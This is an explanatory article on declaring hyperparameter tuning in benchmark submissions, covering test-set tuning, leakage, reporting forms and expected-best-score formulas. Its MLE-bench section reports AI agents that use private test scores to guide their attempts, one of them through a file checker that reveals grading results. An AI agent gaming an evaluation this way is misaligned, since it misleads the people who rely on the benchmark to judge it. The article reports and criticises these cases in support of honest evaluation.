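# Declaring Tuned Hyperparameters in Benchmark Submissions and Re-running the Declared Settings

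## Benchmark scores and the settings behind them

A machine-learning benchmark is a shared task on which researchers compare methods. It consists of a dataset, a scoring rule and, usually, a public leaderboard that ranks submissions by score. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the idea to splitting the data in two, letting people do whatever they like with the first part, and ranking their models on the second.

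A benchmark score depends on the method and on settings that the submitter picked, often after trying many alternatives. Two entries with the same score can therefore have taken very different amounts of trial and error, and the leaderboard may not show this. Some benchmark organisers require submitters to declare every setting they tuned, and some also re-run the declared settings to check whether they reproduce the score.

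### From data to leaderboard

A submitter usually needs three parts of the data: a training set to fit the model, a validation set to choose the settings that training does not adjust, and a test set for the final score. The Open Graph Benchmark (OGB) is a collection of prediction tasks on networks, such as records of who has published with whom. Its *Rules for the Experimental Protocol* apply this division to labels, the correct answers that come with the data. Submitters may use training labels in any way to fit the model, validation labels to choose settings, and test labels only for the final evaluation.

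Models are chosen on a validation set so that other items, which played no part in the choice, can give a fairer measure of the chosen model. The model that scores highest on the validation set does so partly because it is better and partly because it happens to suit the particular items in that set. Its validation score therefore slightly overstates how good it is.

In an invented example, the organisers of a benchmark publish 10,000 photographs of leaves, each labelled with one of ten species, and split them into 8,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. A team builds a small classifier, a neural network that assigns a species to each photograph. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that turn a photograph into an answer, but the team has to choose some other values itself. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The layer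 count sets the depth of the network. The dropout rate is the share of the network's units that are switched off at random in each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual photographs.

These three are hyperparameters, settings that the team fixes before or outside training. One complete assignment of values to all of them is a configuration. The team cannot know in advance which configuration will do best, so it tries several and keeps the one with the best validation score, and this is what "tuning" means. The values it draws on make up its search space:

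| Hyperparameter | Search space | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Layers | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Dropout rate | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.2 |

Five learning rates, four depths and five dropout rates give 100 configurations. A trial consists of training one configuration once and scoring the result. The team trains every configuration twice, so its tuning budget is 200 trials. It keeps the trial with the highest validation score.

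The two trials of a configuration differ only in their seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. The seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs, so different seeds give slightly different scores. On its *Leaderboards* page, OGB asks for the average test score over ten seeds for most of its datasets and strongly discourages submitters from tuning the seed. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) note that a search over hyperparameters can include the seed. A team that tries several seeds and keeps the one with the best score has run such a search.

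The table also omits the number of passes through the training set, which is hard-coded as 40 in the submitted training script. The team does not list this value as a hyperparameter. It may be a default that nobody questioned or a leftover from an earlier search. Either way, it matters. Google's guide for practitioners, *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, points out that a conclusion reached with some hyperparameters fixed may not hold at other values. Such settings are easy to miss. *Position* (2026), which argues for making published results easier to verify, observes that page limits commonly leave some implementation details in the code alone. Even a value that does appear in the paper can differ from the one in the code. For example, *ReproBridge* (2026) records a paper that gives a learning rate of 0.0001 while the released code uses 0.001.

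Finally, the team runs its chosen model on the test set. The model identifies 800 of the 1,000 leaves correctly, so the team submits a score of 80% to the leaderboard. The team compares this with a baseline, the existing method it hopes to beat, which here is an older classifier that scores 78%. For a real submission, OGB's organisers also ask for the validation score, the code, the hardware and, in a separate field, the tuned hyperparameters. Many published scores come with much less information.

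### What a reader can infer from 80%

A reader who sees only a benchmark score of 80% does not know which hyperparameter values the team used, how many others it tried, or which data it used to choose among them.

Nobody else can be confident of training the same classifier without the hyperparameter values. Guessing them is unreliable because the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture, so a value that suits another network may not suit this one.

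Card and colleagues argue that test scores alone cannot establish which of two models is better, and that the comparison must also account for the tuning budget, including how many settings were tried. They drew fifty papers at random from a 2018 conference on language processing and found none that reported every detail they recommend.

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) shows that researchers often depart from the expected practice of choosing settings on the validation set and reporting scores on the test set. The organisers of two widely used benchmarks, ImageNet for photographs and GLUE for language understanding, withhold the official test labels, so researchers commonly report scores on the public validation data. Some also tune on these data, which means their reported scores come from the data that guided their choices. The developers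 of the language model RoBERTa, for example, chose the saved version of the model that did best on GLUE's validation data and reported its score on the same data. The code for three well-known image models even prints the word "test" next to validation results.

Suppose two teams each report 80% on the leaf benchmark. Team A used a different classifier, chose one configuration in advance, trained it once and submitted the result. Team B is the team that ran the 200 trials.

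Team A's figure is a fair estimate of how its trained model would do on new leaves of the same kind. With 1,000 test photographs, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points, so a true accuracy of 78% or 82% would be unsurprising. The figure also shows that a single run was enough to reach this level, but not how high Team A's method could score with tuning or how much the score would change with another seed. If other researchers spent weeks searching for the configuration and Team A copied it from their paper, the score still reflects tuning, even though Team A did none itself.

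Whether Team B's 80% is a fair estimate depends on which data the team used to choose its settings. If it chose them on the validation set and used the test set only once, at the end, the 80% is as fair an estimate for its model as Team A's figure is for Team A's model. In that case, the 200 trials inflated the validation score but not the test score. The 80% still measures the method combined with a 200-trial search, so someone who adopts the method and can run only five trials should expect a lower score.

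If Team B chose its configuration on the test set, its figure is probably too high. Fregonara and colleagues treat a measured accuracy as the configuration's accuracy on the whole population of possible items plus an accidental bias from the particular sample. A team that picks the configuration with the highest accuracy on the test photographs tends to pick one with a favourable bias, which then inflates the reported score. In Fregonara and colleagues' experiments, the average gain from choosing this way ranged from under 0.1 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the task.

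The tie also doesn't mean that the two methods are equally good. More tuning may improve Team A's classifier by several points, or not at all. Card and colleagues found a case in which a simple statistical model beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten tuning trials, but lost to it when both had many more. And if Team B tuned on the test set while Team A did not, the comparison is unfair, because only Team B could fit its settings to chance features of that sample.

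### Undisclosed tuning, leakage and fabrication

Tuning is still legitimate, because a method with a badly chosen learning rate will look worse than it is. Google's guide says that a fair comparison between networks of different depths requires a separate learning rate search at each depth. OGB's organisers even invite outsiders to tune an old method more carefully than its inventors did and submit the improved result.

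Other organisers set rules for the hyperparameter search. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for models that work with geospatial data, allows at most 16 trials per dataset. Submitters must choose a configuration on the validation set, train it five more times, and score those runs on the test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) has a set of rules under which each submitter supplies a search space and every submission gets 20 trials per task, with the whole search repeated five times. Readers of either leaderboard know roughly how much searching lies behind an entry, which Team B's readers would not know if it published only its 80%.

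Undisclosed tuning is easy to confuse with two more serious faults.

One of these is training on test data, the simplest form of what researchers call leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or prepared the data. Their list of types begins with a failure to keep training and test data apart. In the leaf example, the training set might have included copies of 200 test photographs, and the classifier could then get some answers right through memorization. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effect of such copies on eight small tabular datasets by adding a fifth of the test items, with their answers, to the training data. The score, which measures how well a model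 ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose by 1.5 points on average. It rose by 2.6 points for random forests, which can single out individual records, and by 0.7 for logistic regression, which cannot do so as easily.

Leakage can be an honest mistake, and it is common. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 329 affected papers. But disclosing leakage does not make the score valid. Team B can keep its 80% if it discloses its 200 trials on the validation set, because readers can then take the tuning into account. If the team instead discloses 200 duplicates, it has to remove the copies and train again, because the 80% does not measure performance on unseen leaves.

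The other fault is fabrication. The US Office of Research Integrity's *What is ORI's mission?* defines it as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, and excludes honest error from misconduct. A team that typed 80% into the form without training anything would be fabricating, but Team B trained its classifier and got the score it reported. The office also defines falsification, which includes leaving out results so that the record misrepresents the research. A critic could argue that Team B's 199 unmentioned trials fit this definition, and would have a decent case if the team had claimed to have run the classifier only once. The case is weaker if the team just didn't mention the trials, since so many papers in the field leave out details of their tuning. The office's definitions apply only to research that the US Public Health Service supports, so for leaderboards they are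 at most a guide to how the terms are used.

Tuning on the test set falls between these categories. The model never trains on the test items, but their answers influence which model is chosen. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, calls this "selection leakage" and separates it from the "memorization leakage" of a model that has trained on copies of test items. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems that carry out research do so honestly, and for some of its tasks the grading rules treat undisclosed tuning on test labels as fabrication. That seems too strong for scores that came from real runs, and "falsification" would be more accurate. Fregonara and colleagues do not want the practice to become normal, but they ask researchers who tune on test data to say so openly. On that view, failing to disclose the tuning is again a large part of the offence, though here the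 score is still biased after disclosure.

### Declaration and re-running

Benchmark organisers have two remedies for undisclosed tuning. The first is a declaration, in which submitters list the hyperparameters they tuned, the values they searched and the values they selected. For Team B this would be the table above, ideally with the number of trials, the data used to choose the values and the hard-coded 40. A declaration's accuracy depends on the submitter's memory and honesty.

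The second remedy is for someone other than the submitter to run the declared configuration and compare the new score with the reported one. This would probably expose an invented 80%, since there is no reason the declared values should produce it. It would do little to expose undisclosed tuning, because Team B's configuration would score around 80% again whether or not the team had mentioned the other 199 trials.

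## What a complete declaration of tuning contains

Team B's table in the leaf example shows which values the team tried and which it kept. A reader could not work out from it how many trials the team ran or how it picked the winner. A complete declaration has five layers: the final values, the search space, the number of trials and the search method, the selection rule and the data it used, and the earlier exploration that shaped the search space. With some invented history added, Team B's would look like this:

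| Layer | Team B's entry |
|---|---|
| Final values | Learning rate 0.001, 4 layers, dropout rate 0.2, 40 passes through the training set |
| Search space | Five learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.01, depths of 2 to 5 layers, five dropout rates from 0 to 0.5 |
| Trials and search method | Every combination, twice each with different seeds, for 200 trials |
| Selection rule and data | The single trial with the highest accuracy on the 1,000 validation photographs |
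| Earlier exploration | About 30 pilot runs, scored on the validation photographs. Learning rates above 0.01 failed, and so did a different type of network. The 40 passes came from an older project |

To train the classifier again, a reader needs the final value of every setting that affects the result, including those nobody tuned. Some organisers get these values by asking for the code. A submission to the leaderboard of *BatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for classifying microscope images of cells, consists of a public code repository and a commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code. This records every setting written in the code, even those the submitter didn't think to mention, but it may not show anything about the settings the submitter tried and rejected.

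A reader who wants to use the method on other data needs the search space, because final values often transfer badly. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, George Dahl and colleagues tested 100 configurations of each of four optimisers, the procedures that update a network's weights during training. They used eight workloads, benchmark tasks that each combine a dataset, a model and a target score. For each optimiser, they looked for the single configuration that held up best across all eight. On its worst workload, that configuration was still 17% to 24% worse than the best one for that workload. The search space also shows whether a kept value lies at the edge of the range. Team B tried learning rates on both sides of 0.001. If it had kept 0.01, the highest rate it tried, a higher one might have done better.

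Readers need the number of trials and the search method to work out how much compute the search used, and therefore how much tuning a baseline should get in a fair comparison. A grid search tries every combination, so readers can calculate the number of configurations from the search space. A random search samples combinations and can stop after any number, so the submitter has to state the number.

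Whether a search space is a good choice also depends on the budget. Dahl and colleagues gave one optimiser, AdamW, two search spaces. The narrow one allowed learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005. The broad one allowed 0.000005 to 0.02 and had wider ranges for two other hyperparameters. The researchers ran 100 configurations from each space and used the results to simulate many searches of 20 trials. The narrow space did better on all eight workloads. For one image-recognition network, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one. With enough trials the broad space would do at least as well, because it includes everything in the narrow one, but 20 trials were too few to find its good regions reliably. Dahl and colleagues add that reporting exact tuning protocols, or even search spaces, was still not standard in the literature.

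The selection rule and the data it is applied to determine whether the final score is a fair estimate. The data matter more, for the reasons given about tuning on the test set, but the rule has some effect too. Team B kept its best single trial. If it had averaged the two trials of each configuration, it might have picked a different configuration whose score depended less on a lucky seed.

Organisers often restrict how submitters may use the data. OGB's rules bar submitters from using validation labels as model input or in gradient-based search. The one exception is a dataset about scientific collaborations, where teams may also train on the validation labels once they have fixed all their hyperparameters. *BatchBench* bars submitters from using data from its four held-out image sources to train or choose a model.

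The earlier exploration shows how far the submitter had already fitted the search space to the benchmark. Team B settled on its five learning rates after watching higher ones fail on the same validation photographs, so the range is less impartial than it looks. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) is a good example of declaring such history. It describes a system tested on 22 of the easier competitions in OpenAI's *MLE-bench*, in which AI agents build models for 75 past competitions from the data-science site Kaggle. The paper discloses that the system's developers could see the grades between rounds of development and that these grades influenced their later engineering. It also states that its headline figure summarises the best results of the whole campaign and does not estimate how a finished agent would do in one attempt. Readers learn more about the score from these two disclosures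 than they would from a list of final settings.

### The Open Graph Benchmark's form

In the field for tuned hyperparameters on OGB's submission form, submitters also have to disclose how much they tuned each one. The organisers provide a sample answer in a compact notation. In it, "num_layers: [4*,5]" means that the submitter tried four and five layers and kept four. The asterisk marks the value that the submitter chose on validation performance. The full sample decodes as follows:

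| Name in the sample | Meaning | Values tried | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| lr | Learning rate | 0.001, 0.01 | 0.001 |
| num_layers | Number of layers | 4, 5 | 4 |
| hidden_channels | Width of each layer | 128, 256 | 256 |
| dropout | Dropout rate | 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| epochs | Passes through the training data | None listed | Early stopping |

Early stopping means that the program ends training when the validation score stops improving, so there is no fixed number of passes to list.

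The same list of four hyperparameters with two values each could describe searches of very different sizes. The list gives at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations. If the submitter trained each of them with ten seeds, the search took 160 runs. If the submitter trained each one once and used ten seeds only for the final score, it took 16. A submitter who started with one configuration and changed one value at a time could have tried every listed value in only five runs.

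The sample therefore leaves out the search method, the number of trials per configuration, and any ideas that the submitter dropped. A team that spent a month on a different kind of layer and then dropped it could submit the same answer. The organisers do ask "how much" submitters tuned, and a conscientious submitter could add these details, but nothing in the sample indicates that they should.

Other parts of the form fill some of the gaps. Submitters must include with their code the exact command that reproduces the result, which should reveal the values they never tuned. Overall, the form covers the final values, the search space and the selection data fairly well, but it hardly covers the trials and earlier exploration.

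The public leaderboard shows none of the tuning information, so readers can't tell from it whether the top method had ten times as much tuning as the runner-up. OGB says that the information is left off "for the time being" and that the organisers want the record to encourage fair model selection. A submitter who has to write down which values validation performance favoured may still be less tempted to choose them on the test set, and the organisers can consult the record if anyone questions an entry.

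The benchmark's 2022 large-scale challenge, a contest on much bigger datasets, gave the list even less weight. In OGB's *Learn about team registration and test submissions*, the organisers ask for almost the same line of hyperparameters, but under a heading that calls it extra information "irrelevant to winner decision". This is defensible for a contest. The organisers withheld the test labels, so teams could not legitimately tune on them, and they awarded the prize for the best predictions, however long the search took. According to OGB's *Learn about the rules of the competition*, teams could use the training and validation data however they liked, and only winners had to publish their code and a technical report. OGB requires both from every submitter to the permanent leaderboards for the same datasets.

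Declarations may also be worth collecting in a form that a program can read. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the public records of SWE-bench, a benchmark on which AI agents repair faults in real software. Only 61 of the 134 entries in its Verified section had a single usable label for the underlying model. Submitters had written one model's name in two different ways, and some had entered a web address instead of a name. Free-text accounts of 200 trials will be much harder to compare across entries than this single field.

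### Which settings count as tuned

OGB requires submitters to list the hyperparameters they tuned. A setting can reasonably be counted as tuned if somebody compared scores at two or more of its values and used the comparison to choose the submitted value. This applies even if the setting is outside the training script or the submitter doesn't think of it as a hyperparameter. Some settings are still hard to classify this way.

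A team that reports the average over a set of seeds it fixed beforehand has not tuned the seed. OGB lets submitters either leave the seeds unfixed or use the numbers 0 to 9. Using 0 to 9 is safer, because a team with unfixed seeds could run several batches of ten and submit the best batch, and its entry would look just like an honest one.

With early stopping, the stopping epoch (the number of passes completed when training ends) comes from a rule that the program applies separately in every run. The submitter should declare which score the program watched, how long it waited for an improvement, and the maximum number of passes. The submitter should also declare which data the score was computed on, because each check is another chance to select a model that scored well by chance. If Team B had saved its classifier after each of the 40 passes and kept the best version, its 200 trials would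 have produced 8,000 candidates, though versions from the same run would be very similar. OGB's rules for the large-scale leaderboards list both training on test labels and early stopping on them as obvious misconduct.

Batch size is the number of examples the program processes before each update of the weights. Teams often choose the largest batch that fits in their hardware's memory. A batch size chosen this way is not tuned, because the team did not compare scores. It still belongs among the final values, since the best learning rate often depends on it. A team that tried batches of 32 and 64 and kept whichever scored higher has tuned the batch size and should say so.

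A preprocessing threshold is easy to overlook because it is applied before training starts. Team B might discard training photographs below some level of sharpness. If it tried three cut-offs and kept the one with the best validation score, the cut-off is tuned, and the search space is three times as large as the one in the team's table. OGB requires teams on its large-scale leaderboards to provide their code, including the preprocessing, which would reveal the chosen cut-off but probably not the two rejected ones. The team could also easily leave the cut-off hard-coded, a problem covered in a later section.

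It is harder to decide whether choosing an architecture counts as tuning. OGB's own sample lists the number and width of the layers, so its organisers regard some of a network's design as tunable. A team that scored five types of network on the validation set and submitted the best was also tuning. Researchers rarely call this tuning, because the architecture is usually the invention they are presenting and the failed versions were part of inventing it. Dahl and colleagues have a similar problem with batch normalisation, a common component that could belong either to the model or to the training algorithm. It seems best to treat the final architecture as the method, and to report the rejected ones under earlier exploration if the team scored them on the benchmark's data.

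If a team copied a value from an earlier paper, as Team A might have done, it should name the paper and describe the search behind the value if the paper reports it. If that search used the same benchmark, its selection effect carries over with the copied value.

The earlier authors may also have tuned for a different purpose. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on the same image-recognition task for training lengths of 186,666 and 233,333 steps. They repeated the winning run of each search with 20 seeds and got nearly identical median errors of 22.7% and 22.6%. Researchers who want the lowest possible error tend to allow plenty of steps. If someone else then copies the longer schedule as a baseline in a test of training speed, the baseline trains for 25% more steps than it needs, and a new method can look faster without being any better.

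### Effort that nobody can count

The hard cases suggest a more basic objection, that nobody can say how much tuning a method has had. Dahl and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to quantify the tuning effort behind a training algorithm. They imagine researchers who try 1,000 methods on a few workloads and publish the one that seems to work "without much tuning". The published method may have needed only a handful of trials, but picking it out of 1,000 was itself a search. The same selection can happen across a field, because researchers publish the methods that did well and drop the rest, and no single team would have a record of it.

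They answer that tuning "off the books" is not a concern if the resulting algorithm also works on new workloads. They therefore recommend larger and more varied sets of workloads, strict limits on tuning for each one, and perhaps randomly generated variants that submitters can't prepare for. Their own benchmark has 24 such variants, three for each of its eight fixed workloads.

This is a good answer for a general-purpose training algorithm. If researchers discarded 1,000 methods before finding an optimiser that trains unfamiliar networks quickly, its users have no reason to mind. The answer is weaker for an ordinary leaderboard entry, which reports a score on one dataset and doesn't show how the method performs on others. Success on new workloads also doesn't show how many trials a user will need on each of them. Dahl and colleagues still see a use for declarations, and argue that researchers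 should treat the tuning protocol as part of the algorithm, so that one optimiser with two search spaces counts as two methods.

The difficulty mostly affects the layer on earlier exploration. Software can log every trial in a team's final search, but the team can't accurately quantify two years of reading, hunches and abandoned prototypes. A more realistic declaration for this layer is a short written account of what the team tried on this benchmark's data, roughly how often it looked at the scores, and what it changed as a result.

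### The MLE-bench dispute

Another objection is that disclosure may put honest submitters at a disadvantage. This became a practical problem on MLE-bench in 2026. OpenAI made the benchmark's test sets by splitting the public training data of old competitions, and submitters run the grading software themselves. An agent's developers can therefore see its test scores at any time and even feed them back to the agent while it works.

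In February, hundredwz (2026) submitted an agent called LoongFlow, with public code, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. AtrixTang, another participant, read the code and objected that the agent scored each attempt against the private test answers and used the result to guide its next attempts. A third participant, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could tell whether entries without public code did the same, and asked for a marker on the leaderboard. AtrixTang replied that being open about a method does not make it valid and that such entries belonged on a separate leaderboard. Joe Needham, a maintainer, answered that source code and full method details were not mandatory, but that a column showed whether the code was available.

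The maintainers accepted the entry and added a column for known leakage. According to a footnote in OpenAI's documentation, they mark this column when authors themselves note that their agent uses leaked test labels. In one version of the table, two of the 26 entries were marked, LoongFlow and an agent called Disarray. Twelve entries had no available source code, and 11 of those were unmarked. An empty cell could mean that the agent never saw a test score or that its developers had not said that it did.

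The maintainers later moved the two marked agents to a separate table. In March a participant complained that this punished teams for being open, while entries that nobody could check passed as compliant. By their count, only 15 of the 28 entries left on the main table had a complete published implementation, and at least two of the 28 also relied on test results to guide their runs. The participant wanted a single table again, with columns for test-set feedback, hardware and outside knowledge.

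The complaint is right that if the maintainers act only on what authors admit, a team does better by staying quiet. The suggestion that open entries suffer while closed ones prosper is less convincing, because Disarray had published no code and was identified only through its developers' own statement. AtrixTang also made a fair point that disclosure does not correct an inflated score, so separating such scores was reasonable. But the maintainers did not give the other entries comparable scrutiny.

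A second case shows how disclosure can expose a team that denies any fault to further questions. BenMyoung, in *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, submitted an agent that would have taken first place and stated that no test scores had guided it. Participants asked for code or logs. The team at first declined, noting that several other leading teams had not published theirs, but then released code from five competitions. The released code let one participant discover that the agent's tool for checking its files ran the full grading command, which prints the score and the medal thresholds, although MLE-bench supplies a checker that does not reveal them. BenMyoung replied that the tool showed the agent only whether a file was valid. The part of the software that could confirm this was not public, so participants could not verify the claim.

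By late April the maintainers had paused submissions while they revised the process. *Praxist* (2026), which tests agents on all 75 competitions, reports only runs that its authors graded on their own hardware. It leaves out the public leaderboard because the entries there follow different run conventions.

Organisers can reduce the disadvantage of declaring honestly by asking every team the same questions. Terminal-Bench (2025), which runs a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, found that a submission in line for first place had changed the time limits. Its organisers accepted that the team had acted in good faith, replaced the score with a footnote until the team resubmitted, and wrote a checklist for approving later entries. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), submitted to MLE-bench in May, declares that the agent received no signals from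 the test set. This is still only the submitter's word, but if the maintainers require the statement from every team, one that has used the test scores will have to lie about it rather than leave the matter out.

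## How choosing the best of many runs raises a reported score

Team B in the leaf example kept the best of 200 trials. That trial's validation score is probably high partly because the search found a better configuration and partly because the trial was lucky. The better configuration is a real gain from the compute the team used, but the luck won't help anyone who uses the classifier. A reader who knows only that the team ran 200 trials can't tell how much of the improvement was real, but can estimate it roughly from some arithmetic and a few very large experiments.

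### The real gain from searching

The real gain can be large, especially for small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models of different sizes with randomly drawn configurations and measured how badly each model predicted text, in bits per character. For models with 4 million weights, 7.9% of the configurations came within 0.1 bits of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million weights. A team that draws ten configurations therefore has about a 56% chance of finding at least one this good for the smaller model, and about a 96% chance for the larger one.

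The researchers also tried to work out how prediction improves as models grow, using the best result from a fixed number of configurations at each size. They saw no pattern with four configurations per size and a clear but imprecise one with 64, and they needed 256 to get an accurate curve. So a submitter who reports hundreds of trials on a small model may simply have been thorough.

### The part that is only luck

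To see what luck adds, suppose that every configuration in a search has a true accuracy of exactly 80%, so that there is nothing to find. Each measurement differs from 80% by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single trial scores 80% on average. The highest of several independent trials scores more:

| Trials | Expected best score |
|---|---|
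| 1 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.5% |
| 30 | 82.0% |
| 100 | 82.5% |
| 200 | 82.7% |

A single measurement has a probability of about 0.84 of staying below 81%. The probability that all ten stay below it is 0.84^10, or about 0.18. The team will therefore report more than 81% in about 82% of ten-trial searches, for a configuration that is no better than the others.

The inflation grows quickly at first and then very slowly. The first ten trials add 1.5 points, while going from 100 trials to 200 adds about 0.2. A rough trial count in a declaration is therefore enough to estimate how much luck raised the score, as long as it distinguishes one trial from ten and ten from a hundred.

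The inflation is also proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so using four times as many validation items would halve both. The relevant noise is usually smaller than the standard error of a single score, which was 1.3 points for 1,000 leaf photographs, because only errors that differ between configurations can lift one above another. If the validation set happens to contain many blurred leaves, for example, every configuration scores lower and the winner stays the same. Trials that make mostly the same mistakes therefore inflate the best score less than their number suggests.

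In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained an image classifier 10,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged about 90% and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Picard notes that computer vision researchers widely consider a difference of this size significant enough to argue for publication at a selective venue. A standard deviation of only 0.24 points would produce such a range over 10,000 runs.

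Noise can be even smaller. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) retrained several configurations of a network for the ImageNet photographs 128 times each. For all but the poorer configurations, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.12 points. At that level, the best of 100 equally good configurations would gain about 0.3 points from luck. The one-point example is therefore too pessimistic for a large photograph benchmark, though not for a test with a few hundred items.

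### Why a fresh test set removes the luck

A configuration's validation score is its true accuracy plus its luck on the validation items. When the team runs the winning configuration on new items, its true accuracy stays the same, but its luck on the new items averages zero. In the example with equal configurations, the best of 100 trials has an expected validation score of 82.5% and an expected test score of 80%.

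In most searches, some settings really are better than others. Suppose the true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of one point, in addition to the one point of noise in each measurement. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 points, and the best of 100 measures about 83.5% on average. Real differences account for half the variance, so on average half of the winner's 3.5-point lead is real, and its expected score on a fresh test set is about 81.8%.

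Luck can also make a team choose a worse configuration, a loss that a fresh test set can reveal but not undo. With perfect measurements, the team would have found a configuration with a true accuracy of about 82.5%. It ended up with 81.8% because it sometimes preferred a lucky configuration to a better one. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) examines this kind of loss in the public records of seven earlier tuning studies, excluding searches that barely improved the test score. In about 60% of the remaining searches, the final winner did at least as well on test data as every configuration that had led earlier in the search. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first configuration tried. The rate of such losses varied a lot between studies, and one study showed almost none.

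Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, gives the most direct evidence that a lucky seed's advantage disappears on new data. Jordan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 seeds and split the test set into two halves of 5,000 photographs. Average accuracy on the whole test set was 94.42%, and some seeds exceeded 95%. But the quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. After full-length training, the networks' errors on different photographs were almost independent, so each network's score behaved like the total of thousands of weighted coin tosses.

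Jordan did find real differences between seeds when training was very short or unstable, or when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Whether the differences are real also depends on what is measured. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often a proof can guarantee that small changes to an input will not alter a model's answer. The correlation between seeds' results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for handwritten digits, but as low as 31.1% for a dataset called Mars Frost. A seed that does well on both sets has produced a better network, and anyone who keeps that network will benefit. But someone who retrains the same configuration with another seed should still expect the average result, which is a good reason for leaderboards such as OGB's to ask for a mean over several seeds.

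All of this depends on nobody using the test scores to choose among runs. If someone does, luck will again raise the published score. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* that the same happens when researchers choose among prompts for a language model.

### The expected best score for a given budget

A team that has run 50 trials has enough information to estimate what it would have reported after five. In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge, Dallas Card and colleagues proposed that researchers publish this estimate for every budget up to the one they used. Their formula is

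E(n) = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The budget of interest is n trials, and E(n) is the expected best validation score after n trials. V is the validation score of one randomly drawn configuration, and v is each distinct score the team observed. P(V ≤ v) is the share of observed scores at or below v, and P(V < v) is the share strictly below it. Σ means the sum of the products over all values of v. Raising a share to the power n gives the probability that all n trials fall in that range, so the bracketed term is the probability that the best of n trials is exactly v.

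Suppose a team ran five trials and got 76, 78, 79, 80 and 82. For a budget of two trials, the calculation goes as follows:

| Score v | Share at or below v | Share below v | Probability that v is the best of two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 − 0 = 0.04 | 3.04 |
| 78 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 | 9.36 |
| 79 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 | 15.80 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 | 22.40 |
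| 82 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 − 0.64 = 0.36 | 29.52 |

The products add up to 80.12, so someone who can run only two trials should expect about 80.1, although the team would normally have published 82.

The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate how much tuning a published score would take. Dodge and colleagues did this for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a passage of text. Using random search, they found that the expected best score matched the one in BiDAF's original paper after 55 trials, or about 18 days on a single graphics processor. The original paper did not report how the model was tuned. That tuning may have taken far less than 18 days, because experienced researchers who adjust settings by hand can start close to a good configuration. The figure is better read as the time an outsider without that experience would need, and it depends on the search space that Dodge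 and colleagues chose. The same method can expose weakly tuned baselines, but it needs a trial count to check against, and only 10% of the fifty conference papers in their survey gave one.

The curve uses validation scores, so it rises with luck as well as with real improvement. If all configurations were equally good, it would still climb from 80% towards 82.5% over 100 trials. It also assumes that the trials are independent, as they are in a random search. The assumption fails when a person looks at each result before choosing the next configuration.

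### Corrections to the formula

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the formula's estimates are too low on average for any budget above one trial, unless all the scores are the same. This happens because the formula allows the same observed trial to appear more than once in a hypothetical set of trials. With the five scores above, for example, a hypothetical pair can contain the 76 twice.

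Their alternative counts only sets of different trials. Five scores form ten such pairs. The best score is 82 in four of them, 80 in three, 79 in two and 78 in one, which gives an average of 80.4. The two formulas compare like this:

| Budget | Original formula | Unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| 2 trials | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| 3 trials | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| 4 trials | 81.0 | 81.6 |
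| 5 trials | 81.3 | 82.0 |

In a simulation based on two real document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that at some budgets the original formula, averaged over many samples, ranked the worse classifier higher.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*. They accepted that their original formula was biased but showed that the unbiased one varies more from sample to sample. In their simulation, the original formula had a lower average squared error. When they compared a neural network with a simpler model, using between 15 and 30 trials of each, the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice of model more often. They continued to recommend the original.

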